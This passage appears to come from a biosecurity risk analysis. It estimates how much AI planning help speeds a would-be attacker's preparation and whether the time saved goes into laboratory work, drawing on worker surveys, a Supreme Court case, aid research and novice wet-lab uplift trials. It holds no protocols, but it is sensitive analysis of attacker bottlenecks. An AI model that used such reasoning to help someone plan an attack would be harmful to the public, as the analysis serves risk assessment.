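In a later survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, which corresponds to an r of 0.67. But when METR asked about the value of what they produced, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much as without AI, depending on the question's wording. Producing the same value as before would take 50% to 71% of the time, so r would be between 0.29 and 0.5.

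METR expected this difference because people use AI for extra tasks that would not have been worth doing by hand, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. A planner could likewise use AI to compare ten designs when two would have been enough, and end up with no more free time than before. Since r counts only planning that the actor would have done anyway, the answers about value are the better guide. Even these may be too high, as METR warns that people in its 2025 trial overestimated the time saving by about 40 percentage points. Subtracting 40 points from 0.67 leaves 0.27, although the error was measured with early 2025 tools and may not apply to 2026 tools.

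### Checking and wrong advice

Checking the AI's answers uses up some of the time it saves. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, 83% of the people with AI tried to verify its answers at least once, and about half were unsure which of several models to believe. This caution may not have helped them, because the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, and novices who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. On questions like these, a novice who checked very little might have saved more time and lost little accuracy.

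Skipping the checks is riskier when a mistake will waste weeks of work, and a novice's confidence is a poor guide to when it is safe. When AI users in that study were completely sure of an answer, their average accuracy was only about 45%, compared with about 35% for people without AI.

Anthropic's experts described errors that would be expensive to discover late. The model tended to choose complicated approaches over simple, practical ones, stated speculation as confidently as established fact, and rarely challenged a user's mistaken assumption. In a separate trial, graders found that it had added detail to ideas that could never have worked.

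Suppose AI saves 100 hours of planning but adds a one-in-five chance of a mistake that wastes 300 hours in the laboratory. The expected loss is 60 hours, so the net saving is 40 hours. People also make mistakes without AI, so only the additional ones count against it. In Anthropic's protocol trial, biologists using Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than those with only the internet. For people like them, AI probably reduced the number of serious mistakes. It is more likely to add mistakes for specialists working in their own field, who would have made few without it.

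### Money

There is much less evidence about money. Planning from public sources costs little, so any savings come mainly from avoiding paid advice, courses and mistaken purchases.

Hired advice is potentially the largest saving. As a rough guide to the price of skilled time, METR paid the developers in its first trial $150 an hour, and participants in the Scale AI and SecureBio study earned $28 or $50 an hour. At $150 an hour, replacing twenty hours of advice would save $3,000, but only for an attacker who would otherwise have hired an adviser. For someone who would never have risked telling an outsider about the project, AI saves nothing on advice, although it may provide advice they would otherwise have done without.

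Suppose a telescope builder has $1,000 and would spend $100 on a course and $100 on a part that doesn't fit. If AI replaces the course and halves the expected cost of wrong parts, it saves $150 of that $200. A subscription costing $60 over the project reduces the net saving to $90, so r for money is 90/200, or 0.45. Another builder learns from free websites and would waste only the $100 on the wrong part. AI saves that builder $50 but costs $60, so r is slightly negative. The model's tendency to suggest complicated designs could also raise spending, since a more elaborate telescope needs more parts.

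AI can speed up parts of buying, such as searching, comparing products and writing orders. It can't change prices or make a parcel arrive sooner. If the builder spends four evenings finding a supplier for the mirror glass and then waits three weeks for delivery, AI might cut the search to one evening, but the delivery would still take three weeks. How much that wait matters depends on whether the builder has other work to do in the meantime. Anthropic thinks materials for biological work have become easier to obtain, but attributes this to falling costs and standardised products. It credits AI with lowering barriers to information and know-how.

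The share of planning money that AI saves (r) is around zero for an actor who relies on free information, but it could exceed one half for someone who would otherwise have paid for courses or advice. Even a high r may free very little cash, because planning usually takes a small share of the budget.

### A range for r

One way to estimate r for time is to divide planning into parts. The table assumes that reading takes half of planning time, choosing and designing an approach 30%, and finding and ordering 20%. The shares and savings are guesses, but the savings follow the evidence in being largest for reading and smaller for decisions that need judgement. The fourth row subtracts the time spent checking the AI's work, as a percentage of the original planning time.

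| Part of planning | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (50% of the time) | saves 50% | saves 80% | saves 90% |
| Choosing and designing (30%) | saves 10% | saves 40% | saves 70% |
| Finding and ordering (20%) | saves 20% | saves 40% | saves 60% |
| Time spent checking | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Net saving rate (r) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

A reasonable range is therefore about 0.2 to 0.7, with 0.5 as a working figure. The low end is close to the 18% reduction that METR measured for its returning developers, which was probably an underestimate. The working figure matches the survey's highest answer about value, and the high end is slightly above the median worker's claim about speed.

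The range applies to someone who would have completed the planning without AI, to roughly the same standard. For a specialist planning familiar work, r could still be zero or negative, as it was for the developers in METR's first trial. The range doesn't apply to a novice who could never have produced such a plan, because there is no time spent without AI to compare with.

The weakest point is that all the measured hours come from software. None of the biology studies described here measured how long people took to reach the same standard of plan. Programmers can usually run their code and see within minutes whether it works, so an AI's mistakes are fairly quick to catch. Someone planning laboratory work may have no such test until that work begins. Checking the plan carefully beforehand could therefore take far longer than checking software, and r could fall below 0.2 even if the AI were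 as good at planning laboratory work as it is at software.

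## Do people spend what they save on the hardest task?

If AI saves an attacker ten evenings of planning, the laboratory work gains only the evenings that the attacker then spends on it. The fraction of the savings that goes to laboratory work is the transfer rate m, which matters as much to the laboratory multiplier g as the saving rate does.

Nobody appears to have measured m for attackers. The nearest evidence comes from a court case about whether peaceful help for terrorist groups frees resources for violence, from research on what governments do with foreign aid, and from studies of workers and scientists who use AI.

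### The Supreme Court on freed resources

In the United States it is a crime to knowingly give "material support" to an organisation that the Secretary of State has designated as a foreign terrorist group. Material support includes money, weapons, training and expert advice. Two American citizens and six American organisations wanted to help the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in Turkey and the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam in Sri Lanka. Both groups had carried out many deadly attacks, but they also did political and humanitarian work. The plaintiffs proposed to train PKK members to settle disputes peacefully under international law, teach them how to petition the United Nations, and campaign politically for Kurds and Tamils. They asked the courts to stop the government from prosecuting them for this work.

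The Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that support meant for peaceful purposes "frees up other resources" that a group may then use for violence. He relied partly on a State Department official's statement that terrorist groups do not reliably separate charitable and military funds, and that some had spent charitable donations on arms. He also gave reasons unrelated to freed resources: support makes a group look legitimate, a group can use peace talks to buy time, and American help for the PKK would anger Turkey, an ally.

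A congressional report that the government cited in the case went further, saying that paying for a group's lawful activities frees "an equal sum" for terrorism. This amounts to assuming that m is 1. The majority didn't need to go that far, because it only had to decide whether Congress could reasonably ban the support. It deferred to Congress and the State Department on the facts, and said that conclusions about national security must often rest on informed judgement rather than concrete evidence. The ruling therefore shows that six judges found the transfer plausible, but it doesn't estimate how large the transfer is.

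Justice Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, accepted that money is *fungible*, meaning that one dollar can replace another, but doubted that the same was true of lessons in peaceful advocacy. He saw no obvious way that teaching the PKK to petition the United Nations would free up resources, as a gift of money, food or computer training would, and he noted that the government had produced no empirical evidence that it did.

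Breyer counted computer training as fungible, so his distinction was not simply between money and advice. A more useful test is whether the group would otherwise have paid for the help. Donated computer training saves money for a group that needs working computers, because it would have bought the training anyway, while a volunteer international lawyer saves nothing for a group that would never have hired one.

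AI planning help is more like the computer training. An attacker can't skip planning, so an AI system that does part of it replaces work the attacker would have had to do. Breyer's objection is stronger for planning that the attacker would never have done without help, because help with that planning saves no time or money.

The majority answered Breyer in a footnote, saying that help with lawful activities also makes it easier for a group to attract funds and goods. That may be true, but it concerns raising new resources and doesn't support the idea that a group shifts existing ones to other uses.

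Legal scholars have been critical. Said (2011), in *The Material Support Prosecution and Foreign Policy*, accepts that the "money is fungible" theory seems to make sense in the abstract, but argues that prosecutors should have to show that humanitarian support for a particular organisation actually facilitates violence. He discusses five officers of a charity, the Holy Land Foundation, who were sentenced to between fifteen and sixty-five years in prison. The government conceded that they had no connection to any act of violence and that the charity had provided genuine aid. Said had defended a client in another material-support case, so he was not neutral. David Cole, who had argued *Holder* for the plaintiffs, objected in a 2012 article mainly on free-speech grounds.

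Said's demand for specific proof is fair for the reallocation argument too. But an attacker has to make a smaller shift than the PKK would have had to make, because the attacker only moves savings from one stage of a project to the next, not from peaceful work to violence.

### Foreign aid and the flypaper effect

Economists have tried to measure this kind of transfer in foreign aid. Suppose a government plans to spend $10 million on clinics, and a donor gives it another $10 million for them. If the government still spends its own $10 million on the clinics, they get $20 million. If it spends that money on something else, the clinics get only the $10 million they would have had anyway, and the donor has in effect paid for the something else. An auditor who checked only that the donor's money reached the clinics could not tell the two cases apart.

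AI help with planning is like the donor's gift to the clinics. Donors usually want the recipient to keep spending its own money on the clinics, but under the reallocation argument, laboratory work benefits only if the attacker shifts their own time and money away from planning.

Time and money saved on planning may not move to laboratory work. In a 1995 article, James Hines and Richard Thaler reviewed research on grants from central to local governments and the *flypaper effect*, so called because money sticks where it lands. In theory, a town that receives a grant should act as if its residents had become richer by the same amount, and pass most of the money on to them through lower taxes. Public spending would then rise by perhaps five to ten cents per dollar of grant. The studies they reviewed found increases of between about 25 cents and a full dollar.

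Estimates for aid vary at least as much. Chunling Lu and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2010 that governments in developing countries cut their own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14 for each dollar of health aid they received. Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid re-examined the data in 2012 and found no significant cut after removing outliers and conflicting figures. In a 2013 study of education and health aid, Nicolas Van de Sijpe found that technical cooperation, which consists largely of experts and training, displaced little of what governments spent themselves.

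Technical cooperation is the form of aid most like AI advice, so Van de Sijpe's result is a reason not to assume that m is high. The aid possibly freed no money because governments would not have bought the same advice themselves. Whether the recipient would have paid for the help anyway is also what separates computer training from lessons in petitioning the United Nations. An attacker who would have done the planning anyway does save resources by using AI, so the low figure for technical cooperation may underestimate m in that case.

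Even the highest aid estimates don't translate directly into m, because they measure how much money governments moved out of health, and governments could have spent that money on roads, debt or tax cuts. Similarly, an attacker who saves time on planning may spend some of it outside the laboratory.

A common explanation of the flypaper effect is that people keep a separate mental budget for each purpose. If so, the effect on m depends on how the person draws up the budgets. A telescope builder who has set aside sixty evenings for "the telescope" will probably spend any saved evenings on the mirror, but one who has set aside twenty evenings for "reading about telescopes" may just read more.

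### What workers do with saved hours

Workers who use AI mostly say they spend the time it saves on more work. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Among chatbot users, 85% said they moved the time saved to other job tasks. Tax and employment records partly support these answers, since chatbot use had no detectable effect on recorded hours or earnings, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2%.

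The 85% is a share of people, not of hours, so it doesn't mean that m was 0.85. The "other job tasks" also may not be the hardest ones. Between 8% and 17% of users, depending on whether their employer promoted chatbots, had taken on new tasks because of the chatbots, and some of these tasks were checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Recorded hours can't show whether people worked less hard during the day.

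The savings were also small. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, put the average at 2.8% of working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. People can easily use up a spare hour without deciding what to do with it, but that is much harder with a whole day. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 9% of American workers say AI saves them eight or more hours a week, and that this group accounts for more than half of all the hours saved. An attacker who halved months of planning would be more like these workers than like the average Danish worker, but Lazer and colleagues' published findings cover who saves time but not how they use it.

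In a field experiment with an AI office assistant, by contrast, workers seem to have taken at least some of the time they saved as free time. Eleanor Dillon and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 firms, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used the tool spent about two hours less on email each week. They also worked less outside normal hours, and the researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of their other tasks.

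The two results are compatible. Employees who finish a task early during the working day usually can't go home, so they spend the time on another task, but in the evening they are free to stop, and many would rather do so. A lone attacker with a job would be planning in the evenings, with no employer to decide what comes next, and so may behave more like the office workers answering email at night. But someone determined enough to plan an attack presumably cares more about the project than most people care about their email.

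### Scientists and their backlogs

Scientists are a better comparison, because many of them both plan experiments and carry them out. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They put most of this time back into research. The average covers only those who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

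"Research" covers reading and writing as well as experiments, so the survey doesn't show how much of the saved time went to laboratory work, though it gives some hints. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection. And 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

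A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even if scientists move much of the time they save to the bench, so a growing backlog doesn't show that the saved time went into having more ideas instead of testing them. Suppose a scientist works forty hours a week, spending ten on producing ten hypotheses and thirty on testing ten. If AI halves the time needed to produce each hypothesis, it frees five hours.

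| Share of freed time spent on testing (m) | Hypotheses per week | Tests per week | Weekly change in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 10.8 | +4.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 11.7 | −1.7 |

In this example, the backlog grows unless more than about 86% of the freed time goes to testing, because an hour is now enough to generate two hypotheses but complete only a third of a test. A growing backlog is therefore evidence against m being very close to 1, but it does little to show whether m is 0.1 or 0.8.

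Some scientists may also have wanted to do more experiments but been unable to, for example because they were waiting for a machine, a delivery or a result. In that case a low m reflects a shortage of something other than time, and an attacker could face the same shortage.

Among scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Checking a plan already counts against the saving rate r, so counting it again in m would understate the effect. However, some of what health and life scientists called checking may have been bench work. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu, notes that they spent the largest share of their saved time on checking, and that for them it can mean testing the output in a laboratory.

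Most of the scientists also said that AI was making research agendas broader and more ambitious, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Gamble reads the second answer as a sign that AI makes it easier to do more of the obvious work faster. If so, scientists would be spending the time they save on the easy part of the job.

An experiment with social scientists points in a similar direction. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a randomised trial among researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. Anthropic gave 400 of them free access to its own agent, Claude Code, for two months. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. They were also more likely to use AI to check whether their results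 held up under different assumptions (39% against 28%), so some of the effort may have gone into improving papers rather than producing more of them. The extra projects may still lead to papers, since six months is a short time to finish one.

This section leaves out a well-known 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for its withdrawal. The paper, by an MIT doctoral student, reported that AI had taken over much of the work of generating ideas at a large materials laboratory, and that the scientists there had moved their time to judging which candidates to test. It seemed to be almost direct evidence that people reallocate the time they save. Articles written before the announcement, and some written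 since, still cite it.

### Where else an attacker's saving could go

An attacker who cared only about success and understood where attempts fail would spend each spare hour where it would most raise the chance of success. If the laboratory is the stage that limits success, and extra hours there help, m would be close to 1. The "focus" mechanism in economics rests on much the same assumption about workers. Real people have other uses for their time, and the studies of workers and scientists include examples of most of them.

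The simplest other use of saved time is leisure, including sleep for someone who was already tired. Rest could help indirectly if it improves the person's work or makes them less likely to give up, but m doesn't include that effect.

Spending the saved time on further planning is more likely than it sounds, since the technical workers in METR's survey used AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. An attacker also has reason to put off laboratory work, because it is difficult, exposes them to harm and arrest, and makes their intention harder to deny. Someone who is frightened or unsure can keep improving the plan indefinitely and feel that the project is advancing.

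If people choose a more ambitious aim, spending the saved time in the laboratory may not raise their chance of success. Suppose the builder spends all ten saved evenings on the mirror but chooses a much larger one because the planning went well. Then m is 1 and g is 1.25, but the larger mirror may need twice as much work, so the builder is more likely to fail than before. For an attack, this is only partly reassuring, because the more ambitious attempt could do more damage if it did succeed.

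The attacker could also finish earlier. A completely committed attacker with no deadline, who would have kept working in the laboratory until an attempt succeeded, could still have an m of zero.

| What matters | Pushes m towards 0 | Pushes m towards 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | No deadline, so faster planning means an earlier finish | A fixed end, such as savings running out |
| Beliefs about the task | The actor thinks a good plan is most of the work | The actor knows that the laboratory is where attempts fail |
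| Room for more laboratory work | Money, equipment or waiting times already limit it | The actor can use extra hours at once |
| Division of work | The person who saves time can't do laboratory work | One person does both jobs |
| Form of the saving | Odd half-hours | Whole free days |
| Attitude to risk | Planning feels safer, so the actor lingers there | The actor is in a hurry to begin |

Beliefs about the task may matter more for beginners than for experts. A beginner who has never failed in a laboratory has little reason to expect the trouble Olvera describes, and a fluent AI-written plan might make the remaining work look easier than it is. Beginners may therefore be among the least likely to set aside extra laboratory time, even though they need it most.

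Saved money is easier to move to laboratory work than saved time, but a person living on one income can also spend it on rent. A group with a separate project fund would probably put more of its savings into laboratory work than an individual who keeps project and household money in the same account.

For a lone actor who has some kind of deadline and does all the work, m is plausibly between 0.2 and 0.9, with 0.5 as a working figure. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. If planning takes a third of the time and AI halves the planning time, g is between 1.05 and 1.23. The upper half of the range for m deserves somewhat more weight for anyone who would have reached the laboratory without AI, because getting that far shows that they don't spend all their time planning.

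## Does more laboratory time lead to success?

The reallocation argument holds only if extra laboratory effort raises the chance of success. No published trial seems to have tested this directly by giving some beginners more laboratory hours than others and comparing how many succeed. The closest is the Active Site trial, which gave everyone the same hours and varied their access to AI.

### The Active Site trial

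*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave each 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of the time with the safety filters switched off.

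Participants had no training beyond safety rules and a short course on using AI. They received a goal for each of five tasks, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available materials, some irrelevant, and had to work out the rest. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

The trial suits the reallocation argument because participants chose how to divide their sessions between reading and laboratory work. The rules also banned them from studying the tasks at home, so all their reading and laboratory work had to fit within the same 156 hours. An AI model that shortened the reading would have left more time for laboratory work.

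The main measure was whether a person completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (cloning), and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table combines these figures with the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial.

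| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only | Median attempts to succeed (AI, internet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a pipette accurately (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 5, 8 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 3, 4 |
| Cloning | 16% | 18% | 2, 2 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 2, 2 |
| Measuring RNA (extra task) | 10% | 7% | 2, 2 |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | – |

AI made the clearest difference in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, who had no AI. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance, but the difference in speed was significant. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet group by day 45. The AI group did no better in cloning.

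Almost everyone had expected more participants to succeed. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) forecast 12% and 27%. They were wrong about both the effect of AI and how many beginners would succeed without it.

### What the hours bought

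Because the comparison between groups tests the effect of AI, the effect of laboratory time is easier to see in how success built up within each group.

Pipetting is the clearest example of practice helping. So few people passed at first that on the second day the organisers relaxed the standard for moving on to other tasks. By the end, about four in five had met the original standard, and the median successful person in the internet group needed eight attempts. That is far fewer than the fifty or more attempts Olvera says students sometimes need for one manual technique, though the techniques and standards may differ.

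More time also helped participants succeed at cell culture. If the trial had ended after a month, fewer than half of the internet group would have passed, and participants were still succeeding in the seventh week. Each attempt also involves waiting for the cells to multiply, so extra hours at the bench help little without extra days. Quicker planning would therefore help mainly by letting the work start earlier.

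The cloning results look different. People who succeeded needed a median of two attempts, yet more than 80% never succeeded in the roughly six weeks the task was open. In the repeated-attempts model, this looks more like inability than bad luck. It isn't conclusive, because the median leaves out everyone who failed, and some of them may have made only one or two attempts before turning to something else.

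There is better evidence that people differed a great deal in skill. If success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production, about four people would have managed both, but at least nine did. The result is the same among only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, so dropouts failing everything doesn't fully explain it. Hong and colleagues also found that a statistical model predicted the results much better when it let participants vary in skill. People who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, while prior experience of biology made no clear difference.

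As in the earlier case of inability, differences this large make extra time less useful on average. But eight weeks is too short to distinguish people who would never succeed from people who were slow.

### More attempts or better ones?

Extra laboratory time alone should let someone make more attempts without making each one better, whereas better instructions or better advice at the bench should reduce the number of attempts they need. In the trial, AI users who succeeded needed fewer attempts at pipetting and cell culture, which suggests that the main cause was direct help or a better plan rather than extra time.

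Extra time could still have contributed. Suppose participants in the internet group spent a third of their 156 hours reading and planning, and AI halved that. Suppose also that all the saved time went to laboratory work, since they couldn't go home early. Laboratory time would then rise from 104 hours to 130, making the multiplier g 1.25. If failure at cell culture were bad luck, the extra time alone would raise the success rate from 55% to 63%, more than half the way to the AI group's 69%.

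For the three core tasks together, the same g would turn five successes in a group into about six, a difference no trial of this size could detect. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 AI, but it is almost no evidence about a reallocation effect of the size the earlier sections make plausible.

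The virus production results weakly suggest that time saved on one task went to another. Participants could start producing virus only after keeping their cells healthy, and AI users reached that point sooner, which left them more time for virus production. Fourteen AI users succeeded, compared with nine people in the internet group. But a difference of five people could easily be due to chance, AI may have helped with virus production directly, and both groups scored 13% on a separate intermediate measure.

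### Faster orders and mental effort

For cloning, participants had to choose materials from the laboratory's list and request them. AI users made their first requests sooner than the internet group, but they did not make a correct request any sooner.

The saving rate r depends on when planning is counted as finished. AI appears to have saved time if planning is timed up to the first order, but saved about none if it is timed up to the first correct order. A beginner who cannot tell a good order from a bad one will see only the apparent saving, and so may start laboratory work early.

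Wrong orders also wasted little money or time in the trial, because the materials were free and already in the building. An actor making the same mistakes outside the trial would spend more money and more weeks, because they would have to pay for every order and wait for each replacement to arrive.

The trial also provides evidence about attention, because participants rated the demands of each task every day they worked on it. In the last week, mental demand averaged 5.0 with AI and 5.2 without it, and time pressure averaged 4.0 and 4.1. Effort and frustration were slightly lower with AI, but Hong and colleagues judged the groups similar throughout.

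If AI had taken over most of the thinking, the gap should have been wider. But the scores don't rule out that AI saved some attention. AI users got further than the internet group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so some may have used the attention they saved for harder work and ended the day just as tired as they would have been without AI.

Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

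### Why the trial cannot settle the question

AI users could consult the models all day, whether they wanted a reading list or needed to know why their cells were dying. The trial therefore measured the direct effect and the reallocation effect together. Attempt counts are only weak evidence of how much each contributed.

Active Site also supplied the laboratory and everything in it. An actual attacker would have to find materials, pay for them, and set up somewhere to work. The study therefore left out planning work where AI might save time, but also delays and expenses that would limit how much laboratory work anyone could do with that time. Hong and colleagues warn that participants never joined the tasks into one continuous project, and that the results do not show whether a novice could set up a working laboratory.

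Only nine people finished the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order of the groups. The researchers later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The gain is modest and quite possibly real, and it includes every way AI might have helped.

The participants' circumstances also differed from an attacker's. Active Site paid them by the hour, and they did not risk arrest or have to live on their savings. They had to attend for four hours whether or not they had saved any time, so the trial did not test whether people choose to spend saved time on laboratory work.

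Laboratory success is also only part of an attack. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a future trial found a fivefold gain from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely.

### When the plan is wrong

The most natural reading of the cloning result is that people had workable plans but failed at the laboratory work. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials and 56 of those requested the right ones, by Hong and colleagues' count, but only 12 went on to succeed.

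In a later reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans dispute that reading. They checked the notebooks to see what participants had used. Many had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 31 of the 60 were following a plan that could not have worked, however skilfully they carried it out.

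Of the remaining 29 people, who all had a workable plan, twelve succeeded. That is 41%, compared with 21% by the original count. Some of the 31 would have failed anyway, and people who choose the right materials may also be more careful at the bench, so 41% is best read as an upper estimate of how often a novice with a good plan would succeed. Even so, 41% is high for people with no training and a few weeks of practice.

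More laboratory time would not have helped those 31 people unless they used it to discover their mistake. If all 60 had had workable plans and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as actually did, with no extra laboratory time. Under the same assumptions that gave a g of 1.25, moving time from reading to laboratory work would have added at most about three successes, unless people got better with practice.

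So planning still limited about half of the AI users in this task. This counts against the claim that better plans change little. It also weakens the reallocation argument, because someone who quickly settles on a wrong plan only gains more time to carry out that plan.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better. If so, AI can now improve a beginner's plan more than the trial showed. Spare laboratory time is also more useful than the trial showed, because extra hours can help only people whose plan could work, and there should now be more of them.

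### A second attempt at Los Alamos

A much smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), let participants try again after failing. The participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, who had never done laboratory biology. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use o1, an OpenAI model. Their task was to get bacteria to make a harmless protein, which took about three days.

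On the first attempt, three of the five people in the AI group succeeded, as did one of the five in the internet group, which worked without AI. Everyone who failed could then try once more. On the second attempt, one of the two people in the AI group succeeded, as did one of the four in the internet group. The paper gives the internet group's final total as three out of five, but its counts add up to two.

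By those counts, allowing a second attempt raised the number of successes from four to six. Four of the ten people succeeded on their first attempt, and two of the remaining six succeeded on their second. Ten people are far too few to tell from the lower success rate on second attempts whether the failures came from bad luck or inability.

During the second attempts, an expert also gave brief guidance to anyone who had reached a dead end and offered assistance to people who were stuck. The study therefore shows, at best, how much a repeat attempt helps someone who has an expert available.

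AI also slowed the participants down at the bench. People said they lost time searching o1's long, overly detailed answers for the part they needed. While preparing the study, the researchers had tried a different version of ChatGPT that could process images and speech, and it kept giving instructions to press a red button on machines that had none.

### Can practice replace a mentor?

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that beginners lack tacit knowledge, but they disagree about how people get it, and therefore about what an extra month alone in a laboratory would achieve.

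One side thinks beginners mostly need practice. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an essay by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (SecureBio, October 2026), argues that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different lengths of time to learn. Their estimates are roughly as follows.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
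| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that misuse depends mainly on the more basic skills, that training material is easy to find, and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that about 7,500 students enter an international genetic engineering competition each year.

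Those numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of them learned it from someone else. Jia and colleagues also mention amateurs, some of whom work at home. These amateurs are more like a lone attacker, but there are far fewer of them.

Others argue that know-how depends more on people and organisations than on laboratory hours. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from the history of state programmes that knowledge builds up in stable, well-managed teams, and that money and time often failed to make up for the lack of such teams. Olvera takes a similar view of how individuals learn.

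The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement often takes years and requires access to mentors, and the other side can accept that a person can learn to use a pipette without a teacher. Much of the dispute is about which of these skills an attack would need.

They do make different predictions about extra time. If success depends on practice, a beginner who gets ten weeks in the laboratory instead of eight should do noticeably better, and the gain should be largest for someone who would otherwise have stopped just short of competence. By the estimates in the table, manual techniques take a few weeks longer without a supervisor. AI help with planning could plausibly free that much time in a long project, in which case the saved weeks would partly make up for the lack of a mentor.

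If success depends mainly on mentoring, an isolated beginner should improve for a while and then stop. Two more weeks in the laboratory add little once the person is repeating a mistake they cannot see. The same two weeks could help a small group much more if one member is experienced and can explain each failure. On this view, the reallocation effect is weakest for the lone beginner.

The Active Site results support the practice side on basic skills. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. The popularity of YouTube suggests that watching someone do a task can replace some of the teaching.

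But hardly anyone completed all three core tasks, as the mentoring side would predict. The practice side answers that 156 hours is only about four weeks of full-time work, at the bottom of the range that Jia and colleagues give for a whole procedure. Active Site partly attributes the low completion rate to the compressed timeframe. The two sides would expect very different results from the same participants after six months, but nobody has run the trial for that long.

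The errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the notebooks fit the mentoring side better. A supervisor would probably have spotted many of the unworkable plans in minutes, but people working alone persisted with them until they gave up or the trial ended. More practice at the bench would not have fixed these errors, because they lay in the plans rather than in manual skill. AI could in principle have corrected them, but the models of mid-2025 often introduced them instead.

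### AI as the mentor

The dispute would matter less if an AI model could do a mentor's job. Part of the evidence that one could is the test in which o3 outperformed most specialists on troubleshooting questions. But o3 was among the models available in the Active Site trial, and its users still did no better on the core tasks.

Poor use of the models may be part of the reason. METR (2026), an account of the trial by one of the people who ran it, notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though images might help a model identify what had gone wrong. It adds that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well. However, participants who uploaded more images or used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture.

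Newer models are much more capable, but they still seem to struggle to choose what to do after a disappointing result. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took twenty real decisions from drug discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents the records available at the time, and asked them for the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria.

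The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but didn't recognize which fact mattered. This is a real weakness, because recognizing that is a large part of what a mentor contributes. It may matter less for beginners, whose mistakes are usually more ordinary than the decisions in LabBench. The marking also depended on the original laboratory's decisions, so an agent could lose marks for a different but reasonable choice.

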